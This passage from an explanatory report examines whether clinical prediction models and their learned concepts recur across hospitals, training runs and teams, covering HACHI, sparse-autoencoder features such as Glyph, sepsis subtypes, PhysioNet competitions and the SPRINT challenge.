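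After Round 2, the team worried that different clinicians would answer vague questions differently, so it required definitions with examples. "High-risk surgery" became "major or high-risk, e.g., major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500mL". The anaesthetist also suspected that patients' regular medicines mattered, so the new instructions mentioned them. No question mainly about medicines reached the final model, however.

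The team credits the more precise wording for the rise in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73. The later period doesn't support this, since the AUROC there fell from 0.77 to 0.76. Precise questions may still make doctors' answers more consistent. The team could test this by measuring agreement between two doctors, as researchers have done for the Wells score.

### How far to trust the figures

Both projects used case-control samples, which contain a much higher proportion of patients with the outcome than a hospital would normally see. The kidney sample had 800 patients with kidney injury and 800 without. Sampling this way does not necessarily distort the AUROC, but it makes the predicted risks much too high for ordinary use. If 10% of a hospital's surgical patients develop kidney injury, the odds correction described earlier lowers a predicted 50% to 10% and a predicted 80% to 31%.

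The kidney sample also left out anyone without a creatinine test in the week after surgery. As with the anaesthetic records described earlier, this probably made the patients in the sample sicker than those the model would be used on.

A less obvious problem is that a web page showed the team its results on held-out patients after each round. The team never trained the model on those patients, but it could see these results before deciding what to change. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) note in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that repeatedly consulting the same data can cause overfitting even when no single step looks wrong. If four versions of a model are equally good and their test AUROCs have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest of the four will overstate the true AUROC by about 0.03 on average.

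An error of that size could explain the rise from 0.70 to 0.73, but not the whole rise from 0.60. The improvement at Mission Bay is harder to judge, because the team made its change in response to the poor result there and apparently measured the benefit on the same test patients. The later kidney patients provide better evidence if the team did not look at their results between rounds, but they came from the same hospital, so testing on them is temporal validation.

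The researchers suggest that clinicians could answer the questions while seeing a patient, without a language model. But the models' weights come from what a language model found in written notes. If a doctor didn't mention a child's gait, the language model would normally answer "no" to the question about normal gait, while a doctor who watched the child walk would often answer "yes". This is the measurement problem described earlier, and it could change the model's accuracy even at UCSF. UCSF says the researchers plan to test the models in real clinical settings, which should show how much the difference affects accuracy.

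### Would another team build the same model?

The researchers say they don't know whether a different team would have reached similar accuracy or found similar concepts. Another team could easily have made several decisions differently, for example by accepting the lower accuracy at Mission Bay or building a separate model for each campus. Sivaraman and colleagues describe the reweighting as a choice based on fairness that an automated system would not have made.

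Even UCSF's rounds produced quite different models. Loss of consciousness was the only concept in all four brain injury models. Altered mental status, seizures and the Glasgow Coma Scale each appeared in two, and each of the rest appeared in only one. The Round 2 and Round 3 kidney models had almost the same AUROC in the later period, but only about half of their concepts clearly match. For instance, both included chronic kidney disease, serious infection and heart disease, but only Round 2 included cancer and only Round 3 included sleep apnoea. The instructions changed between rounds, so this doesn't show what would happen if a new team started with the same instructions.

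To find out, several teams could each build a model from the same records, with the same outcome, language model, number of questions and hours for review. Bertran and colleagues use a similar design with AI analysts, which work independently on fixed data while a separate AI system audits each run. A test of HACHI would need human clinicians, because the test is meant to measure their judgement. No team should see the final test patients until every model is finished.

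Each team should also run the search several times with the same instructions. HACHI splits the data at random and a language model's output varies, so one team's runs can produce different models. If models from different teams differ no more than models from one team's repeated runs, the choice of team has made little difference. Additional runs without human feedback would show what the clinicians added, which Sivaraman and colleagues say is hard to quantify.

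Comparing the concepts is harder than comparing AUROCs, because two teams can word the same idea differently. One solution is to answer both teams' questions for the same notes and see whether the answers match. Percentage agreement would be misleading for rare concepts. If two unrelated conditions each affect 5% of patients, and no patient has both, the answers still agree for 90% of patients. Kappa would avoid this problem because it corrects for chance agreement.

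Agreement between the teams would not prove that they had found the right concepts, since they might all have relied on the same language model's medical knowledge. In the first brain injury round, the UCSF researchers tried one check on this by also running the search without telling the language model which outcome it was predicting. The search still found useful predictors, including a few that PECARN uses.

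A simulated outcome would allow a stricter check. Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and generated an artificial outcome from five known concepts, including smoking and unemployment. They measured concept precision (the share of the model's concepts that were correct) and concept recall (the share of the correct concepts that the model found). A team that chose six questions and matched four of the five true concepts would have a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%. This check still has limits, because BC-LLM produced several versions of the smoking question that could not be distinguished using the data.

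HACHI's code is public, so a team at another hospital could run it on its own notes. But if that team got a different model, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the team, the patients or the way the notes were written. To separate the team's effect from the hospital's, UCSF and the second team would each have to build a model from both sets of notes. UCSF's notes are not public, though the researchers say they can share de-identified data on reasonable request.

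## Tests of whether learned concepts recur across hospitals and training runs

HACHI's concepts are written questions, so a clinician can read them and object to them. Most neural networks don't provide a written list of their concepts, so researchers have to find the concepts in a network's internal numbers before they can test whether they transfer.

For a concept, "transfer" can mean four things. Suppose a feature inside a network is strong in patients with cirrhosis, a scarred liver:

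| What may transfer | Question at the new hospital |
|---|---|
| Detection | Can the feature still pick out patients with cirrhosis? |
| Meaning | Does "cirrhosis" still describe the patients with high scores? |
| Association | Do those patients still develop liver cancer more often than others? |
| Weight | Should a high score raise the predicted risk by the same amount? |

A feature can pass one of these tests and fail another. If a cirrhosis feature also responds to a type of surgical drain that only the new hospital uses, it still detects cirrhosis, but its meaning has changed. In the UCSF brain injury model, loss of consciousness meant the same at both campuses but should have had a smaller weight at the second.

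### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the internal numbers of a finished model. It works in four steps:

1. **Encode.** The model turns a patient's scan or record into a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder multiplies x by a table of weights W and adds a constant, which gives every feature in its dictionary a score: z = xW + b.
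2. **Keep the k strongest.** It keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero.
3. **Reconstruct.** Each feature also has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x. Multiplying each surviving score by its feature's direction and adding up the results gives an approximate copy of x. Training adjusts the weights and directions to shrink the squared difference between x and the copy.
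4. **Label.** A person or a language model looks at the patients with the highest scores on a feature and describes what they have in common.

For example, suppose the model's internal numbers for a patient are (4, 3), and three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, the scores are 4, 3 and 4.8. With k = 1, it keeps only the third feature, which has the highest score, and the copy is 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84). The squared error is 1.12² + 0.84² = 1.96, so training would move the directions a little to reduce it.

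The autoencoder is trained without disease labels. Researchers hope that, because it can use only a few features per patient, each feature will represent something recognisable.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a network's internal activations accurately even if the network has learned no concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the activations of two trained image models and, as a check, on those of an untrained network with random weights. The reconstructions explained up to 94% of the variation for the trained models and up to 92% for the random network. But features from the random network were poor at recognising anatomy, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with about 0.91 for the trained models' full activations.

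### Glyph: one dictionary at several hospitals

*Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether such features transfer. The study used abdominal CT scans, the radiologists' reports on them and laboratory results from 14,652 Stanford patients. Three frozen foundation models converted each type of data into numerical representations, and a separate autoencoder with k = 40 learned a dictionary of features for each type. Each dictionary could hold 8,192 features, but they ended up with 3,315 for reports, 343 for images and 627 for laboratory results, or 4,285 in total.

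The researchers then applied the same models and dictionaries, unchanged, to three other groups: 3,667 different Stanford patients, 17,224 patients at a community hospital, and 6,085 patients at four Mayo Clinic hospitals in another state.

To test a feature's meaning, the researchers gave a language model data from 20 patients with high scores on the feature and 20 with scores at or near zero, and asked for a one-sentence description of the high-scoring group. They later gave a language model that description and data from 40 new patients in random order, told it that exactly half belonged to the high-scoring group, and asked it to sort them. A feature passed if the model sorted at least 75% of the patients correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 500 attempts.

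The descriptions of report features passed for 88.6% of features on the other Stanford patients, 76.6% at the community hospital and 86.7% at Mayo. Only 52.5% of image features passed, partly because the language model had to judge them from the written reports. Radiologists who looked at the scans for one of the failed image features found that it responded to badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel, which the reports did not consistently mention.

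The researchers tested each feature for association with 141 diagnoses that patients might receive one to four years after the scan. This gave 604,185 feature-diagnosis pairs, so they set a very strict threshold for significance. At Stanford, 4,463 pairs passed it. These pairs involved 397 features, which the researchers call predictive concepts.

The researchers counted an association as recurring in another group if it had the same direction and passed a looser significance test. By this measure, 69.3% recurred among the other Stanford patients and 74.3% at the community hospital. At Mayo, 54.7% of the 3,109 associations from images and reports recurred. The researchers did not test the laboratory associations there, because fewer than a third of the scans had any laboratory results.

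### Why the recurrence rates are hard to compare

The features appeared to work better at the community hospital than among other patients at Stanford, probably because the community hospital supplied more cases. An association of the same strength passes a significance test more often when more patients develop the disease.

Sepsis shows how much this matters. Suppose a feature raises the odds of later sepsis by 20% for each standard deviation of its score, and does so equally in all three groups. The case counts and thresholds in the paper give a rough estimate of how often that association would pass:

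| | Scans followed by sepsis | Comparison scans | Chance that this association passes | All associations that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Stanford patients | 139 | 1,889 | 48% | 69.3% |
| Community hospital | 623 | 2,117 | 97% | 74.3% |
| Mayo Clinic | 228 | 6,073 | 67% | 54.7% |

The same association, with perfect transfer, would appear to fail half the time at Stanford and almost never at the community hospital.

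The sepsis analysis left out 23,063 of the community hospital's 25,803 scans, probably because few patients had the four years of follow-up required for the comparison group. Patients who developed sepsis did not need four years of follow-up, so their scans make up 23% of those that remained, compared with 7% at Stanford.

Results for ordinary diagnosis codes support this explanation. When the researchers put codes from patients' earlier records through the same procedure, 49.1% of the associations recurred among the other Stanford patients and 63.9% recurred at the community hospital. This increase was larger than the one for Glyph's features, even though diagnosis codes involve no autoencoder. The comparison also favours Glyph, because its features had higher recurrence rates than the codes in both groups.

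Mayo's lower rate is harder to dismiss, because the sepsis counts suggest that its test was, if anything, easier to pass than Stanford's. Some of the failures seem to reflect differences in documentation. A report feature labelled "metastatic disease" (cancer that has spread) had 32 associations with later diagnoses, of which 25 recurred among the other Stanford patients, 26 at the community hospital and none at Mayo. The language model could still identify which patients had the feature at every site, so the feature seems to have kept its meaning. Holland and colleagues suspect that Mayo codes the later diagnoses differently.

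At least for hardened arteries, associations with heart disease recurred more often for features drawn from images than for features drawn from reports. The image associations recurred 96%, 99% and 93% of the time in the three groups, compared with 90%, 98% and 71% for the matching report features. A calcified aorta looks much the same on a scan at any hospital, but radiologists choose whether to mention it in the report.

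An association can also transfer when nobody knows what the feature means. One image feature, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 73 of those associations recurred even at Mayo. It responds to something around the liver, spleen and nearby veins. The researchers compared it with cirrhosis, gallbladder removal and several other conditions, but none fully explained it. They suggest it may be an unrecognised sign of disease. It could also mark general ill health, which would predict many diagnoses at any hospital.

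### Does the same weight transfer?

A feature counts as recurring if its association points in the same direction, even if the association's strength changes a great deal. In the original Stanford data, each one-standard-deviation increase in a report feature for cirrhosis multiplied the odds of later liver cancer by 4.07, after adjustment for other features and basic facts about the patient. The figure was 2.13 for the other Stanford patients, 1.79 at the community hospital and 1.68 at Mayo. For a patient two standard deviations above average on this feature, the original estimate implies about 17 times the average patient's odds, and the Mayo estimate about 3 times.

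Most of that drop occurred between the two Stanford groups. The researchers had chosen associations because they were strong in the original data, and the strongest results in a large search tend to be partly due to chance. The middle figures are also uncertain because liver cancer followed only 4 scans in the second Stanford group and 6 at the community hospital.

Those four adjusted figures share one scale because the researchers measured the feature in standard deviations of the original Stanford data throughout. The recurrence rates are based on unadjusted odds ratios, for which the researchers rescaled each feature separately at each site, so even equal unadjusted odds ratios would not show that the weights are equal. Suppose a feature's score has a standard deviation of 1 at one hospital and 2 at another, and a score one standard deviation higher doubles the odds at both. A score one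 point higher then doubles the odds at the first hospital but multiplies them by only 1.41 at the second. A model that used the first hospital's weight at the second would overstate the differences between patients there.

The right weight for a feature also depends on which other features the model includes. Fluid in the abdomen was associated with 68 diagnoses at Stanford, but 54 of those associations disappeared after adjustment for other features. Cirrhosis often causes this fluid, so the finding adds little to a model that already has a cirrhosis feature. Of all 4,463 associations, only 1,198 remained after adjustment. The researchers chose the features to adjust for separately at each site, so the adjusted figures are not fully comparable between sites. Nobody tested whether a risk model built from these features at Stanford, with its weights fixed, was well calibrated at Mayo.

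### Other tests of fixed features

Fixed weights transferred between hospitals in a study of chest CT scans. Nooralahzadeh, Bogensperger and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders*, used the 1,152 internal numbers that a frozen model called Pillar-0 produces for each scan, without training an autoencoder. For each of 18 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, they chose the ten numbers that best separated scans with the finding from scans without it, and combined them into a score.

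The scans came from two public collections, CT-RATE and RadChest-CT, gathered at different institutions:

| AUROC, averaged over findings | Tested on CT-RATE | Tested on RadChest-CT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores built on CT-RATE | 0.798 | 0.686 |
| Scores built on RadChest-CT | 0.726 | not reported |

RadChest-CT's scores reached 0.726 and CT-RATE's reached 0.686, but on different test patients, so these figures don't show which scores transfer better. On CT-RATE, imported scores did 0.072 worse than local ones. The loss on RadChest-CT is unknown because there is no local result to compare with, and that collection may be harder. Pillar-0 also did worse on RadChest-CT when the researchers gave it only the written name of each finding, with no fitting on either collection. Its AUROC was 0.634 there, compared with 0.682 on CT-RATE.

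This is fair evidence that detection transfers, with some loss. It does not show that the two institutions would pick the same ten numbers, and another of the paper's experiments suggests they might not. When the researchers set a finding's ten chosen numbers to zero and recalculated its score, the AUROC fell by 0.006 on average. This drop is tiny, although it is far larger than the effect on other findings, as they stress. The other 1,142 numbers evidently contain nearly all the same information, so a different ten might have done almost as well.

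Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, tested a change of documentation rather than a change of hospital. Using Boston discharge summaries, they looked for directions inside language models that correspond to 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory or respiratory. They then applied those directions, without refitting, to questions written by patients. The directions retained between 45% and 86% of their above-chance ability to separate the groups. At those rates, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall to between 0.68 and 0.84.

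Whether their features responded also depended on how much text the models received. For each disease group, the ten best features all responded to full discharge notes. When the researchers gave the Qwen models, one of the two families they studied, only the name of a diagnosis, two or three of the ten responded. The researchers take this as a sign that the features track a clinical story and not just vocabulary. A hospital where doctors write short lists of diagnoses might therefore get much weaker signals from the same features.

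For intensive care data, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, built a dictionary of 1,280 features that each combine a few measurements with stretches of time. A stretch has a centre μ and a width σ, and an hour t counts towards it by

g(t) = exp(−(t − μ)² / 2σ²)

A weighting centred at hour 12 with a width of 3 hours gives hour 12 full weight and hour 15 a weight of 61%, so a feature could represent low blood pressure and high lactate around the middle of the first day. Four clinicians found the features plausible, and Yeo and colleagues report that the dictionary transfers to unseen data. But both of their databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, come from the same Boston hospital, so this is weak evidence that the dictionary would transfer to other hospitals.

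### Training the dictionary again

All of these tests keep the features fixed. A harder test is to retrain the dictionary and check whether the same features reappear.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) trained an autoencoder three times on FlatASCEND, a small foundation model for health records. Each run used the same patients, about 19,000 of them, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. Training a prediction model with a different seed can also change the risks it predicts for individual patients, but here FlatASCEND stayed the same and only the autoencoder's dictionary of learned features varied.

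Sainsbury and colleagues compared features by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. They counted a feature as recurring if it had a match above 0.7 in every pair of runs. At layer 6, in the middle of the network, only 21% of features recurred. They cite a figure of 30% for autoencoders trained on language models, so low recurrence is not unique to medicine.

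The features that most resemble clinical concepts were among the least stable. At the network's input, 42% of features recurred, but these mostly responded to single entries in the record, such as one test result. A typical feature there responded to about 3 kinds of entry, compared with 30 at layer 6. One layer 6 feature combined three types of sedative drug and seemed to mark patients on a ventilator. This concept is more interesting than a single test result, but another training run might not produce it.

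The 21% figure makes the dictionaries look somewhat less alike than they are, because they can divide up the same information differently. Suppose one run's dictionary has a single feature for sedation, and another's splits it evenly into three unrelated features, one for each sedative drug. The original feature's similarity to each of the three is 0.58, so it counts as lost, even though the second dictionary contains the same information.

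The researchers also tested FlatASCEND on eICU. They trained the prediction model on MIMIC-IV and applied it to eICU unchanged, but they trained a new dictionary and a new classifier on eICU. Features from the model's layer 6, computed from the first 48 hours of data, predicted death with an AUROC of 0.871, close to the 0.880 from the layer's full internal numbers. The result shows that the model's internal numbers remain useful at other hospitals, but not whether the features found in MIMIC-IV also remain useful there.

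Vaidyanathan and colleagues report something that looks much more stable. They trained a fresh dictionary on a medical language model and recalculated the directions for their 17 disease groups. The new directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.835 to the old ones. However, each of these directions combines many features. It is the average of the reconstructed numbers for notes in the group, minus the average for all other notes:

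direction = average copy (in group) − average copy (others) ≈ average x (in group) − average x (others)

The right-hand side does not depend on the dictionary, so any two dictionaries that reproduce the model's internal numbers well will give similar directions, even if they share no features. The result is good evidence that broad disease groups have a stable place in the model, but very weak evidence that individual features recur.

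### Sepsis subtypes

Researchers have run a similar test on patient subtypes, on a much larger scale. In 2019 an American study called SENECA used emergency patients' records to divide sepsis into four types, α, β, γ and δ. Patients with type α were the youngest and had the least organ damage. Those with type β were older and had long-term illnesses and failing kidneys. Type γ patients had more inflammation, and type δ patients had low blood pressure and liver damage. Doctors hoped that each type might eventually get its own treatment.

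The types came from k-means clustering. The algorithm places four centres among the patients, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patients, and repeats until the results barely change. In *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (June 2026), Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues repeated the clustering on 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo, following the original method as closely as they could. They then assigned each patient to both the nearest American centre and the nearest local one.

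| | Patient visits | Kappa | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Oxford | 15,575 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The adjusted Rand index measures how consistently two groupings put the same pairs of patients together. Like kappa, it is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, but it does not depend on what the groups are called. Both measures were low everywhere, so many patients would change type depending on whose cluster centres the hospital used.

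The types still separated patients by risk. Death within 28 days ranged from 2% in type α to 32% in type δ in the American data, and from 5% to 33% across the corresponding types in Stockholm. Yoon and colleagues point out that almost any method that divides patients by how abnormal their results are can be expected to do this, so the separation is not evidence that the four types are real.

The disagreement may come from the clustering method or the data rather than from the hospitals themselves. K-means results depend partly on chance, and if patients vary smoothly from mildly to severely ill, the boundaries between types can fall in many places. Yoon and colleagues mention two earlier studies in which sepsis types failed to recur even within one hospital. The American records also lacked 12 of the 29 measurements for more than half of patients, and the European hospitals had to replace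 one type of white blood cell count with another. But the Stockholm and Oxford clusterings agreed better with each other, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.57 on Stockholm's patients, so the types are not arbitrary.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by splitting Stockholm's patients in half at random, deriving four types from each half, and comparing the results. If the halves agree no better than Stockholm and the American study do, changing hospitals did not add to the disagreement.

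### Why both results can be true

Glyph's associations mostly recurred at other hospitals when Holland and colleagues kept one dictionary fixed. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained a new dictionary each time, four-fifths of FlatASCEND's features did not recur, even on the same patients. The findings are compatible because of this difference in method.

Suppose one training run produces a feature for cirrhosis and another for fluid in the abdomen. A second run on the same data produces one feature for cirrhosis with fluid and another for fluid from any other cause. The features don't match, so they would count as unstable in a comparison between runs. But any of the four could be associated with later illness at Stanford, Mayo and any other hospital. Similarly, a hospital can apply the American sepsis centres consistently to its own patients even though it would never have arrived at them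 itself.

A published feature can therefore be useful in the way a clinical score is, because other hospitals can calculate it, check what it responds to and measure how well it predicts. But they can't conclude that the model uses that feature in its own computation, or that another team would have found it. Nobody knows how many of Glyph's 397 concepts would recur if Holland and colleagues trained their dictionaries again.

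The missing experiment is to train several dictionaries at each of two hospitals, all on the same frozen model, and compare how often features recur within a hospital and between hospitals. If 21% of features recur between seeds at one hospital and 20% recur between hospitals, the instability comes almost entirely from training. If only 5% recur between hospitals, differences in the patients or their records have changed what the autoencoder finds. Sainsbury and colleagues have already trained dictionaries on both MIMIC-IV and eICU using one prediction model, so they have much of what the experiment requires.

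## Competitions: many independent teams, one dataset

Retraining a network with a new random seed shows how much it varies by chance. A new team adds more variation because it also chooses the method, the inputs and when to stop improving the model. Competitions come closest to measuring this added variation, since the organisers give many teams the same records and score their models on patients the teams have never seen.

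### Sepsis at a hidden hospital system

PhysioNet, a public archive of medical data, holds a competition every year. The 2019 contest, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), asked for algorithms that predict sepsis in intensive care at least six hours before it begins. Teams received the records of 40,336 patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. The organisers withheld the records of other patients from both hospitals and of every patient from a third, unnamed American hospital system. Each record had up to 40 measurements, and an algorithm had to decide every hour whether to raise an alarm.

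The rules banned teams from sharing code, ideas or members. During the official phase, a team could test up to ten entries on hidden Boston patients. But the organisers ran only one entry per team on the full hidden data, so nobody could adjust an algorithm to suit the third system. 104 teams submitted 853 entries, and the organisers could score algorithms from 88 teams.

They scored each hourly decision by its likely value to the patient. If a patient develops sepsis, an alarm earns points from 12 hours before onset until 3 hours after it, with the most at 6 hours before. Silence costs points from 6 hours before onset, and the cost grows with time. If a patient never develops sepsis, an alarm costs a little and silence costs nothing. The organisers then add up the points and rescale the total:

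utility score = (total − total for never raising an alarm) / (best possible total − total for never raising an alarm)

The best possible algorithm scores 1, and one that never raises an alarm scores 0. Suppose the best possible algorithm earns 100 points and one that never raises an alarm loses 50. An algorithm that earns 10 points then scores (10 + 50)/(100 + 50) = 0.40. A negative score means the algorithm's alarms did more harm than good.

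Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, give the winners' scores at each system:

| Rank and team | Boston | Atlanta | Third system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can I get your signature? | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2. Sepsyd | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3. Separatrix | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4. FlyingBubble | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5. CTL-Team | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |

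At the third system, all five would have scored better by never raising an alarm. They could still win because, judging from the scores, that system counted for only about an eighth of the final result.

Ordinary overfitting explains little of this drop. The winning algorithm scored 0.54 and 0.52 on its training patients from two hospitals, and 0.43 on new patients from the same hospitals. Its score fell by about 0.1 on new patients and by more than 0.5 when it was moved to a new hospital system.

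Only one of the top 30 teams, RadAsadi, scored above zero at the third system. It came 11th overall and scored 0.382 in Boston, 0.335 in Atlanta and 0.048 at the third system. The two best scores there, 0.193 and 0.182, came from teams ranked 55th and 59th, neither of which scored above 0.16 in Boston or Atlanta. A hospital that picked a top-ranked algorithm would have chosen badly, but it would have had no good reason to pick the one ranked 55th.

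### Ranking patients and raising alarms

The teams' order looked much more stable when the organisers used AUROC. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

| Correlation between teams' results at | By AUROC | By utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston and Atlanta | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Boston and the third system | 0.94 | −0.03 |
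| Atlanta and the third system | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The teams whose algorithms were best at ranking patients in Boston were also best at ranking patients in the third system. But a team's utility score in Boston did not predict its utility score in the third system.

The alarm threshold may explain much of the difference. Unlike AUROC, the utility score depends on a threshold, and the teams could set theirs only on patients from Boston and Atlanta. Hospitals using Epic's sepsis model could not copy one another's thresholds either. The negative scores also suggest this explanation, because with a high enough threshold any of these algorithms would have raised no alarms and scored zero. A hospital that set its own threshold might therefore have got useful results from some of them.

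A new threshold might not have fixed every algorithm. A rank correlation of 0.94 shows that the teams kept their order, but all of their AUROCs could still have fallen. Reyna and colleagues also report that algorithms that had learned one hospital's data-collection habits tended to do worse at the third system, a problem that a new threshold would not fix.

### When algorithms agree

Reyna and Clifford used three ways to test how similar the competing teams' algorithms were. The similarity matters because people may be tempted to trust an answer about a patient when algorithms from dozens of separate teams agree on it.

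They first compared the code. A program can be drawn as a tree of nested instructions, and the number of edits needed to turn one program's tree into another's measures how different the programs are. This measure misses a lot, because two neural networks can have nearly identical code but very different weights.

They then compared the alarms, using the Jaccard index:

similarity = hours when both algorithms raised an alarm / hours when at least one did

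If one algorithm flags 100 hours, another flags 80, and 60 of those hours are the same, the similarity is 60/120 = 0.5.

The Jaccard index treats every alarm as equally important, so the third comparison used the utility points, u and v, that two algorithms earned in each hour:

similarity = 1 − sum of |u − v| / sum of (|u| + |v|)

Suppose two algorithms each earn 0.8 points for warning of the same case of sepsis, and one of them also loses 0.1 for a false alarm. Their Jaccard index is 0.5, but their weighted similarity is 1 − 0.1/1.7 = 0.94, because they agree on the decision worth the most points.

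The algorithms were especially similar by the Jaccard index at the third system, where most of them did badly. Reyna and Clifford attribute the similarity to errors that many of them shared. The highest-scoring algorithms also agreed closely on most patients there.

An invented example shows why shared errors matter. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and each of five algorithms flags 80% of them and 20% of everyone else. If the algorithms make their errors independently, all five will flag about 16 patients with sepsis and probably none without it, so a unanimous alarm is right about 98% of the time. If all five have learned the same pattern and flag the same patients, they will agree on 40 patients with sepsis and 190 without it. A unanimous alarm is then right only 17% of the time, the same as for an alarm from a single algorithm.

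Reyna and Clifford also combined the algorithms by voting. They chose from 70 that had scored higher than never raising an alarm on both sets of training data. They added one algorithm at a time, each time picking the one that most improved the combined score on those data, and stopped when no addition improved it. An algorithm could be added more than once, which gave it extra votes. A majority of votes was enough to raise an alarm for Boston and Atlanta, but the third hospital system required all but one of the votes.

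The voting model modestly outperformed the individual algorithms at all three systems. Reyna and Clifford attribute the small gain to the high agreement between the algorithms, since voting can only cancel errors that the algorithms don't share.

It is also hard to know how much of the gain at the third system came from combining different algorithms, because requiring near-unanimity makes alarms rarer, as would raising the threshold of a single algorithm. Reyna and Clifford say the utility scores on the hidden patients did not influence their voting model, but by then they knew that most algorithms had failed at the third system. A hospital trying this on its own patients wouldn't know in advance which voting rule it needed.

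The teams may also have been less independent than the rules intended. PhysioNet disqualified five for submitting code very similar to another team's. One of those teams matched, to three decimal places, the scores of the example program the organisers had given everyone, at all three systems. PhysioNet's results also list the same five people on the fourth- and seventh-placed teams, so unless the list is wrong, those two entries were not independent. Even teams that had no contact often used the same software libraries, which Reyna and Clifford think could have made their algorithms more alike.

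They add that the third system's patients may have differed so much that no team could have succeeded without data from some of them. Either way, agreement among teams that learned from the same two hospitals is weak evidence that they are right about a third.

### Chagas disease in three hidden groups

PhysioNet's 2025 contest gave hidden sources much more weight. In *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG*, Reyna, Koscova and colleagues (2025) asked teams to use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to find people with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart years later. Brazil can't give everyone a blood test for the infection, so the score was the share of infected patients whom an algorithm ranked among the 5% of patients at highest risk. Choosing 5% at random would score 0.05. Unlike the utility score, this score needs no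 threshold, because the number of patients to test is fixed.

The organisers received entries from 111 teams and could score 65 of them. All the final test patients came from three Brazilian collections that had never been public. During the contest, teams received feedback on part of one collection, REDS-II, but not on the other two. After the organisers added slightly altered copies of uninfected patients' recordings to two of the collections, about 2% of the recordings in each of the three came from infected patients.

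| Score | REDS-II, during the contest | REDS-II, final test | SaMi-Trop 3 | ELSA-Brasil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median team | 0.279 | 0.275 | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| 1. Biomed-Cardio | 0.445 | 0.468 | 0.376 | 0.125 |
| 2. DlaskaLabMUI | 0.440 | 0.357 | 0.375 | 0.118 |
| 3. AIChagas | 0.360 | 0.382 | 0.329 | 0.129 |

The median score hardly changed on new recordings from REDS-II. It was 15% lower on SaMi-Trop 3, whose patients were similar but whose clinics used different ECG machines and practices. It was 64% lower on ELSA-Brasil, which also used different machines. Reyna and colleagues think the main reason for this larger fall is that most ELSA-Brasil patients had no symptoms and no known heart disease. This is another example of the spectrum effect, with the share of infected patients held constant.

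The top three teams kept a clear lead over the median on REDS-II and SaMi-Trop 3, but their order relative to each other is less reliable. On ELSA-Brasil, the third-placed team did best of the three. ELSA-Brasil has 13,739 people, about 280 of them infected. Testing 5% of them at random would find about 14 infected people, while using the three teams' algorithms to choose the 5% would find about 35, 33 and 36. A difference of three patients is far too small to show which team would do best in a national screening programme.

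The first team adapted a foundation model for ECGs, the second combined several neural networks, and the third concentrated on handling unreliable labels. These different approaches found almost the same number of infected people, so the limit may be how little an ECG reveals before the heart is damaged. Even so, Reyna and colleagues point out that the best algorithms found nearly three times as many infected people as indiscriminate testing would.

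The training data may have encouraged algorithms to recognise where a recording came from instead of detecting infection. One public source contained only infected Brazilians, and another contained only Europeans, whom the organisers assumed to be uninfected, so recognising the source could improve an algorithm's training score. Nobody has shown that the leading algorithms did this. Pathology models can take a similar shortcut with the site codes in The Cancer Genome Atlas.

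### Twenty-nine risk models from one trial

Teams in the SPRINT Data Analysis Challenge had far more choice than those in PhysioNet, where the organisers chose the outcome and the available inputs. SPRINT was a trial that compared intensive with standard blood pressure treatment in 9,361 people, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* invited researchers to find something new in its data. *Submissions from the SPRINT Data Analysis Challenge on clinical risk prediction* (Jackevicius, An and colleagues, 2019) examined the 29 of 143 submissions that tried to predict patients' risks.

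No two submissions used the same list of inputs to predict the same outcome. Age and a history of cardiovascular disease were the most common choices, retained in 12 of the 15 models of treatment benefit that reported their inputs.

An exact match is a strict test, however. The typical model of benefit started with 21 candidate inputs and kept 7, and there are 116,280 ways to choose those 7. Two teams could agree on nearly every input and still have different lists. The average overlap would be more informative, because it could be compared with chance: two lists of 7 chosen at random from the same 21 candidates would share only 2.3 inputs on average. Different inputs can also represent the same concept. For example, several models used an estimate of kidney filtration or a urine test, both of which measure kidney health.

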